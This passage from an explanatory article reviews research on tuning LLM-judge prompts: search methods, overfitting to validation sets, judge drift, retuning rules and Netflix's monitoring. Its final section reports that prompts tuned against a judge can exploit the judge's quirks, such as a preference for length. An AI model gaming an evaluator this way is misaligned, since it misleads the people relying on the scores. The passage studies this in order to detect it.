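These choices give 12,960 possible designs, and HPSS tests only 71 of them. It starts with a standard prompt from MT-Bench and changes one factor at a time, which takes 21 tests including the starting prompt. Each choice's estimated advantage is its design's correlation with human scores minus the average correlation over all choices for that factor. If there were only three scales, with correlations of 0.42, 0.46 and 0.50, their advantages would be −0.04, 0 and +0.04.

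HPSS then keeps the five best designs and creates new ones from them. Most of the time it changes a single factor. The probability of a particular change is proportional to exp(B/τ), where

B = A(new choice) − A(old choice) + λ × √(ln t / M)

A is the advantage, t is the search step number, and M is the number of times the new choice has appeared so far. The last term favours choices that have had few trials, in case their first result was unlucky. In the experiments, τ was 5 and advantages were apparently in hundredths, so an extra advantage of 0.05 makes a change 2.7 times as likely. After each test, the program updates the advantage of the new choice.

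About a fifth of the time, HPSS instead tries the untested design with the highest total advantage. Adding up the advantages assumes that the factors don't affect one another, which a joint search is supposed to avoid assuming. But a bad guess wastes only one test, because the program keeps a design only if it does well when tested.

Wen and colleagues tuned the prompts on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. The table gives Qwen2.5-14B's average Spearman correlation with human scores. The factor-by-factor search fixes the best choice for one factor before moving on to the next. The random search is HPSS without its advantage estimates.

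| Test set | Starting prompt | Factor by factor | OPRO | Random search | HPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.454 | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.511 | 0.636 | 0.629 | 0.650 | 0.697 |
| Hotel descriptions | 0.321 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.336 | 0.366 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.241 | 0.346 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 0.398 |
| HANNA stories | 0.406 | 0.487 | 0.486 | 0.478 | 0.519 |
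| Average | 0.387 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.478 | 0.508 |

HPSS did best on every test set, but the random search achieved three-quarters of HPSS's average gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from testing varied designs on labelled data, and the guidance from past results added the rest. The factor-by-factor search achieved more than 60% of that gain with 21 tests instead of 71, and it is easy to program, so it is a sensible method to try first.

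OPRO clearly improved the judge in this experiment, although it had made the judge worse in Chu and colleagues' experiment. Here it chose from the listed options instead of writing its own instructions, and it had far more labelled texts. Either difference could explain the better result.

Wen and colleagues also report that the tuned 14-billion-parameter judge beat a 72-billion-parameter model with prompts written by people, but the evidence is mixed. The smaller judge was clearly better on SummEval and Topical-Chat, but on HANNA it led by only 0.519 to 0.517. For hotel descriptions, the comparison lists the smaller judge at 0.431, which is GPT-4o-mini's result in the main experiment. The smaller judge scored 0.366 in that experiment, practically the same as the larger model's 0.362. Nobody tuned the larger model's prompts, and doing so might have improved its results too.

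The reference answer mattered more than any other factor. For GPT-4o-mini, leaving it out had an average advantage of about 0.09, while having the judge write one during rating had a disadvantage of 0.13. Yamauchi and colleagues found that reference answers help, but theirs came with the test set, so the two findings are compatible. A judge that writes its own reference may produce a poor one and then mark down good candidates for differing from it. Having the judge write questions about each item also tended to make its scores worse.

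The effect of other choices depended on the judge. Prompts with ten worked examples had an advantage of 0.015 for GPT-4o-mini and a disadvantage of 0.014 for Qwen, although both figures varied widely between tasks. Few people would have tried some of the winning designs. The best prompt for judging the coherence of chat replies had no criteria, and the best one for judging the complexity of stories put the story first and the task description last.

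Gains were smaller for pairwise judging, where HPSS raised Qwen's average accuracy on three test sets from 72.5% to 80.5%. Two-thirds of that gain came from LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 61.9% to 77.8%. On MT-Bench, it rose only from 76.5% to 78.9%. Human-written prompts were probably closer to the best possible for pairwise judging, as Wen and colleagues suggest.

One search takes about 70 times as many calls as there are texts in the tuning half, which cost around $8 per criterion with GPT-4o-mini. After the search, the judge needs only one call per text. On the harder stories in HANNA, GPT-4o-mini with HPSS scored 0.545, below the 0.555 of a handwritten prompt averaged over 20 runs. Averaging HPSS over 20 runs as well raised its score to 0.578.

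### Tuning a judge of images

Written criticism is harder to use when the judge rates images. The optimising model should see many errors at once so that it doesn't write a rule for a single case. But models reason less well when their input contains more than about five to ten images. Captions would take up less room, but an ordinary caption may leave out the flaw that explains the human score, such as a hand with six fingers.

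*Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tunes the judge's prompt, p, together with a second prompt, q, which specifies what a model should describe when it turns an image into text. The judge still receives the images themselves, and only the optimising model works from the descriptions.

In each round, an inner loop tries several versions of q. For each one, the program has the images described, asks the optimising model for a new judge prompt p′, and measures how much that prompt reduces the error:

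score of q = error with p − error with p′

As in OPRO, the inner loop proposes new versions of q based on earlier versions and their scores. The outer loop then uses the best q to update the judge's prompt. If descriptions that mention hands lead to a better judge prompt, the search will favour them.

Pan and colleagues tested their method with three judges and four datasets, using OpenAI's o3 as the optimising model. On a set of safe and unsafe images, tuning raised the macro-F1 of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 0.65 to 0.80 and that of Llama 4 Scout from 0.63 to 0.83. The best rival methods scored only slightly lower, at 0.78 with Qwen and 0.81 with Scout. But these were two different methods, and the one that reached 0.81 with Scout reached only 0.68 with Qwen. The results therefore support a claim of steadier performance better than a claim of much higher scores.

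They attribute this to the tuned descriptions, which they say capture the details that matter. The inner loop also has the simpler advantage of giving the program more judge prompts to pick the best from, because every version of q produces another one. Melcer and colleagues found that choosing from more prompts per round can help on its own. A fair test would give the rival methods the same number of prompts to choose from, not just the same number of rounds.

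### Tuning with few labels or none

Human labels are often the most expensive part of tuning. HPSS beat handwritten prompts even when it used only a tenth of each dataset, or about 100 texts, and it did only a little worse than when it used half. A user who can afford only a few labels can also choose carefully which texts to label.

Active sampling picks varied texts that the judge is uncertain about. If two prompts give the same scores on 80 of 100 summaries, labels for those 80 can't show which prompt is better, so it is more useful to label the other 20. Picking varied texts avoids labelling twenty examples of the same problem. The final test still needs texts picked at random, because the actively sampled set has too many hard cases to give a fair estimate of the judge's overall error.

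ZEPO tunes a pairwise judge's prompt without labels. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can make a judge's preferences lopsided, and judges with fairer preferences tend to agree more with people. ZEPO therefore searches for wordings that make the preferences fairer.

Suppose the program shows every pair in both orders and the judge picks the first answer 80% of the time. The judge must then have changed its verdict on at least 60% of the pairs when the order was reversed, so a wording that brings the figure closer to 50% may well make the judge more accurate. But a judge that chooses at random also picks the first answer about half the time. An even split can help choose between wordings that all make the judge read the answers carefully, but it can't show that the judge applies the right standard.

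A second way to do without labels is to let a judge compare the outputs of different prompts. *UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts that perform ordinary tasks. It grows a tree in which each new prompt is a revision of an earlier one, and a judge compares the answers from the new prompt with those from its parent. The judge sees both orders and rates the strength of its preference from 1 to 5. If s₁ is the rating with the new answer first and s₂ the rating with it second, the combined rating is:

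(s₁ + 6 − s₂) / 2

Peng and colleagues convert these ratings to fractions of a win and use the Bradley-Terry model to compare prompts that were never tested against each other. If a revision wins 60% of the time against its parent, the log-odds are 0.41. If a revision of that revision also wins 60% against its own parent, the log-odds add up to 0.81, which implies a 69% win rate against the original prompt. Errors also add up over successive revisions, so the program marks down uncertain estimates and then compares the most promising prompts directly.

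Applying this to a judge's own prompt would be circular, because a second judge would have to decide which verdicts are better. If that judge favoured markdown, for example, the search would tend to select prompts that made the first judge favour it too.

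## Whether a tuned prompt keeps working

The prompt that scores highest in a search usually does worse on new texts than on the texts used to select it, because its high score was partly luck.

### Why the winning score is too high

In the earlier example with 50 pairs, each prompt's accuracy had a standard error of about 6.5 points. Testing two prompts on the same 50 pairs helps, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out of the comparison. If exactly one of the prompts is right on a share q of the pairs, and d is the true difference in accuracy, the standard error of the measured difference over n pairs is:

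√((q − d²) / n)

With q = 0.2, a small d and 50 pairs, the standard error is 6.3 points. A true gain of 3 points would need nearly 900 pairs to be twice its standard error.

Searching through many prompts adds a bias to this noise. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Let s be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e the measurement error that differs from prompt to prompt. If both follow a normal distribution, the best-looking of K prompts leads the average prompt by

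κ × √(s² + e²)

where κ is 1.03 for 4 prompts and 1.77 for 16. Only a share s² / (s² + e²) of this lead is real. Suppose 16 prompts differ by 2 points (s) and testing on 50 items adds an error of 4 points (e). The winner's measured lead averages 7.9 points, of which 1.6 are real. With 800 items, e falls to 1 point, and 3.2 of a 4.0-point lead are real.

In one set of experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. A program kept each rewrite that scored higher than the current instruction. When the program scored rewrites on 16 items, the final instruction's score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 other items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

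GEPA's scores also overstated the gains from tuning. With 16 validation items, it reported a gain of 18.8 points on the bank messages, but the real gain was 1.2. In mathematics, it reported a gain of 6.2 points, but the prompt had become slightly worse. With 256 items, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

Tuning on more items didn't always produce a better prompt. In the simple rewriting loop, going from 16 to 256 items raised the smaller model's real gain in sorting questions from 13.7 to 24.2 points. GEPA's real gains hardly changed, perhaps because with fewer items it used less of its budget on testing each prompt and could try more prompts. Tuning on a small set can therefore produce a good prompt and still give a very misleading estimate of how good it is.

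None of this requires the prompt to memorise anything, because a prompt containing only general advice can also win a search by luck.

### Keeping some labels out of the search

The usual remedy is to divide the labelled texts into three sets. The optimising model receives the judge's errors on the tuning set, the program picks the best prompt on the validation set, and the user runs that prompt on the test set once, at the end. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the test set mainly keeps the choice of prompt from biasing the final figure, since the model isn't trained on the labels.

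*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares two sets of prompts for checking whether a source supports a claim, a task close to judging. Each set got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by more than 8 percentage points on 120 new examples.

The test set also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. With an error that large, the test can reveal a greatly inflated gain but can't confirm a gain of 3 points.

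A test set also stops being independent once its results influence the prompt, as when a user sees a poor result, edits the prompt and tests again. Dropping awkward items afterwards is worse. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) shows that if the choice of items is unrestricted, k items picked from n can show no errors even when the real error rate approaches 1 − 2k/n. With 50 items picked from 1,000, the real error rate could be close to 90%.

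When several prompts have already been run on the test set, a user can estimate how much the best one would gain by luck alone. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, do this by resampling:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test items, allowing repeats.
2. Compute each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on this sample, and subtract the gain it had on the real test set.
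3. Record the largest result, and repeat the process thousands of times.

The subtraction removes each prompt's measured advantage, so the average of the recorded results is what the best prompt would appear to gain by luck if none were truly better. Marchenko and Somov applied this to 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments. They grouped the comments by the identity mentioned and measured accuracy on the group the model handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected from luck. When the task was deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected from luck.

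### What happens when the texts change

A test set can't show how well a prompt will work on texts unlike those in the set. As the texts change, a fixed judge can come to agree with people less, which is called judge drift. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on answers from older models struggle with answers from newer, stronger models.

Kleinkop and colleagues compared methods for tuning the prompts of judges that score shop chatbots' replies. The replies came from 600 German and English conversations. In each stream of 500 replies, the researchers created drift by making the mix of human scores change abruptly after reply 214. The program retuned the prompt after replies 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only the replies up to that point.

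The table shows the percentage by which tuning the prompt reduced the judge's mean absolute error. Negative figures mean the tuned prompt did worse than the untuned one. Each figure is the median over three streams of one type, which the researchers call Low–First. "Example search" means choosing worked examples with a tree-structured Parzen estimator.

| Judge and method | Before the change (164–214) | Just after it (215–265) | After one retuning (266–417) | After two (418–500) |
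|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric rewriting (medium) | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA then example search | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, SIMBA then rubric rewriting | 57.9 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 4, rubric rewriting (large) | 59.2 | −11.0 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA (medium) | 58.7 | 31.3 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 4, example search (large) | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

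With rubric rewriting, GPT-5.4-nano went from 58% better than the untuned prompt to 12% worse, and ended 25% better. The percentages exaggerate the decline because the untuned prompt's error changed too. The tuned prompt's error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points, while the untuned prompt's error, calculated from these figures, fell from about 0.88 to 0.59 because it happened to do better on the new mix of scores.

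Other streams gave very different results. On one type of stream, the same method with the same judge had 78% more error than the untuned prompt just after the change and 106% more after the next retuning, but it ended with 36% less. On another type, its advantage over the untuned prompt grew from 1% to 27% when the scores changed.

The way the program chose its examples may explain the slow recovery. By default, each retuning used the replies that had arrived since the previous retuning as learning examples, and compared new prompts on the batch before that. At reply 265, half of the learning examples and all the replies used for the comparison therefore came from before the change. A prompt suited to the new mix could easily lose that comparison. The medium version of rubric rewriting also picked the best of 13 rubrics on only 16 replies, so chance could have strongly affected the choice.

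Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the tuned prompts had become specialised to the earlier replies, although their experiment can't confirm this. One possibility is prevalence hacking, where a rubric favours the most common scores and so does worse once those scores become rarer.

No method was best for both judges. Over all nine streams, GEPA followed by example search had the lowest median error with GPT-5.4-nano, while the medium SIMBA search was clearly best with Gemma 4. All twelve combinations of judge and method beat the untuned prompt in the final stretch. However, the untuned prompt may be a weak baseline, because it covers only bias, whereas the human score appears to average ratings of bias, toxicity and personalisation. Some of the gain could come from tuning the prompt to this broader target.

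### When to retune

Retuning the prompt on a schedule is simple, but a change just after one retuning harms the judge's scoring until the next. The alternative is to retune when errors rise. Kleinkop and colleagues tested a rule that retunes the prompt when the judge's average error over the last w human-scored replies reaches a threshold. The prompt can't be retuned again until humans have scored w more replies.

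The researchers tried windows of 20 and 50 replies and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 points, with GPT-5.4-nano on the Low–First streams. For rubric rewriting, the overall error was 0.47 with the short window and low threshold, 0.56 with the long window and high threshold, and 0.53 on the schedule. For GEPA, the errors ranged from 0.49 to 0.54. The researchers compare these with 0.59 on the schedule, but their main results give 0.55 for what seems to be the same setting, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks.

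The best rule also retuned most often. Its threshold of 0.4 was below the judge's average error even in the best run, so it probably retuned nearly every time it could, up to 25 times per stream instead of 6. A schedule that retuned as many times might have done just as well.

Every reply in these experiments came with an immediate human score from the dataset. In real use, ratings arrive late, cover only some of the replies and often conflict. If people rate one reply in 50, a window of 20 rated replies covers 1,000 replies, so a change could go unnoticed for a long time.

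A rule that reacts to errors can also react to noise. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the common practice of running a significance test on a rolling window after every new result. This practice raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each test is another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

Li's alternative keeps a running total W, which starts at 1. Each new result multiplies it by

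1 + λ × (g₀ − g)

where g₀ is the original average gap between the judge's scores and people's, g is the latest gap, and λ is a bet set in advance from earlier results. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1 and W has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the user checks. (This version detects only a judge that has become harsher. A second total covers the opposite case, and using several totals requires a higher threshold.)

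The method looks for changes in the judge model, such as a provider's silent update. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of texts that people have already scored, so a shift in the gap between its scores and the human ones can only come from the judge. In all 60 runs where one Gemini model was switched for another, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change. But it can't detect judge drift in the sense used here, because that requires fresh human ratings of new texts and this set never changes.

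Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how Netflix collects such ratings. Its judges check short messages that explain why a film or series was recommended. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 messages, and the majority decides the correct label. The judge and each rater are then compared with that majority, and an alert follows if

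judge's result < raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation

If three raters match the majority on 92%, 88% and 84% of messages, the average is 88% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge needs at least 80%. The threshold is lower in weeks when raters disagree more. With only three raters, though, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, and one careless rater can lower the threshold a lot.

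An alert triggers retuning, but a person must approve the new rubric, and the old one stays available. The judge never fell below the threshold in the five-week trial, so the trial didn't test whether retuning would have helped. Raters still found faults in the weekly reviews that the agreement figures didn't show, such as comparisons of two stand-up specials with similar labels but very different cultural backgrounds.

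### Moving or editing a tuned prompt

A tuned prompt may have to work with a different model if the provider withdraws the judge model or a cheaper one becomes available. Marchenko and Somov tested this with four prompts that had significantly improved Gemma 3 12B on the group it originally handled worst. None of the gains carried over to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. In three of the eight prompt-model combinations, the new model performed significantly worse with the tuned prompt than with the starting prompt.

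Luck in the original selection could explain why a gain disappears, but not why it becomes a clear loss. The prompts had probably corrected errors specific to Gemma. Across 25 toxicity prompts, each prompt's effect on Gemma's balance between false alarms and missed cases also correlated only weakly (0.28) with its effect on GPT-4o-mini's. Wording that makes one model suitably strict may therefore make another too strict or too lenient. The models used these prompts to classify comments and sentences, so the evidence for judges is indirect, though judges also label toxic text.

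Even with the same model, a prompt edit can fix some cases and break others. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added the same general rules to prompts for several tasks. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the rules raised the number of correct results from 4 to 22 out of 30 for extracting data in a strict format, but lowered it from 26 to 9 for answering questions from supplied documents with citations. With Llama 3 8B, the number on the second task rose from 19 to 22. The tests were small and each ran once, but the drop from 26 to 9 is too large to attribute to chance.

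A judge's average accuracy can rise even when a prompt edit makes some of its verdicts worse. Suppose an edit corrects 12 of 100 verdicts and spoils 9 others. Accuracy rises by 3 points, but if each of the 21 changed verdicts were equally likely to improve or get worse, a gain at least this large would occur about a third of the time. It also matters which 9 verdicts went wrong, because a safety judge that handles tone better but now misses threats is worse for its purpose.

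A user can guard against this by keeping a set of important cases that the current prompt gets right and rejecting edits that break them. The user can also keep the old prompt when nothing beats it on validation data. For one of Netflix's three criteria, a version of the tuning that used only wrong labels made the judge worse in every round, so the program returned almost the original rubric.

Requiring statistical significance at every step of a search is too cautious, however. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, it reduced the real improvement in sorting questions by 7 to 12 points, because most good edits couldn't pass the test either.

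### Tuning the system that the judge assesses

The methods above tune the judge's own prompt against human ratings. They can also tune the prompt of the system that writes the answers, with the judge's score as the standard. The search can then select prompts that score well only because of the judge's mistakes. If the judge favours long answers, for example, a prompt that asks for more detail can score higher without making the answers better.

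Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for answering open questions from Swiss law exams. They used ProTeGi, which revises prompts using written criticism, with feedback from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). They used answers to 60 questions to generate the criticism, another 240 questions to choose the best prompt, and 2,541 to test it. The table gives the gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

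| Model answering | Strict judge's score, tuned with strict | Strict judge's score, tuned with lenient | Lenient judge's score, tuned with lenient | Lenient judge's score, tuned with strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

For all four models, prompts tuned with the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores more than prompts tuned with the strict judge raised the lenient judge's scores. For three of the models, prompts tuned with the lenient judge even got higher scores from the strict judge than prompts tuned with the strict judge did. Tuning against a group of judges and using the lowest score, which was tried with one model, gained only 0.79 points.

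Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's criticism led to narrow prohibitions and rules about particular cases, including one about how Swiss tax law treats general partnerships. The lenient judge's criticism led to general plans for an answer, such as identifying the type of question before choosing a structure. General plans are more likely to help with new questions, whichever judge marks the answers.

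The experiment has only one judge of each kind, so something other than leniency could explain the result. For example, Qwen3-32B may give more useful feedback. Each condition also had only one tuning run, and another run might have produced quite different prompts.

A gain that holds under a second judge is less likely to come from the first judge's quirks, but both judges may have the same bias. The researchers examined the ten answers with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but all ten were also longer. No legal experts marked the test answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain a human examiner would recognise.

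Testing on new questions alone can't show whether a tuned prompt exploits weaknesses in the scoring method. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned an agent's prompt on 24 validation tasks and tested it on 500 tasks about other topics, where its score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This is good evidence that the gain wasn't just luck in selecting the prompt. But the same method scored both sets, so an agent that had learned to exploit the method's weaknesses would have done well on both. Checking for this requires a different judge or, better, human judges.

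A judge can also select for its own mistakes even when nobody tunes a prompt. At Netflix, when the judge rejects a message, the model that wrote it receives the judge's reason and gets up to three more attempts. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a bad message 10% of the time. If all four drafts are bad and the errors are independent, the chance that the judge accepts one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The weekly human sample therefore has a separate group for messages that passed only after revision, where such errors should be most common.
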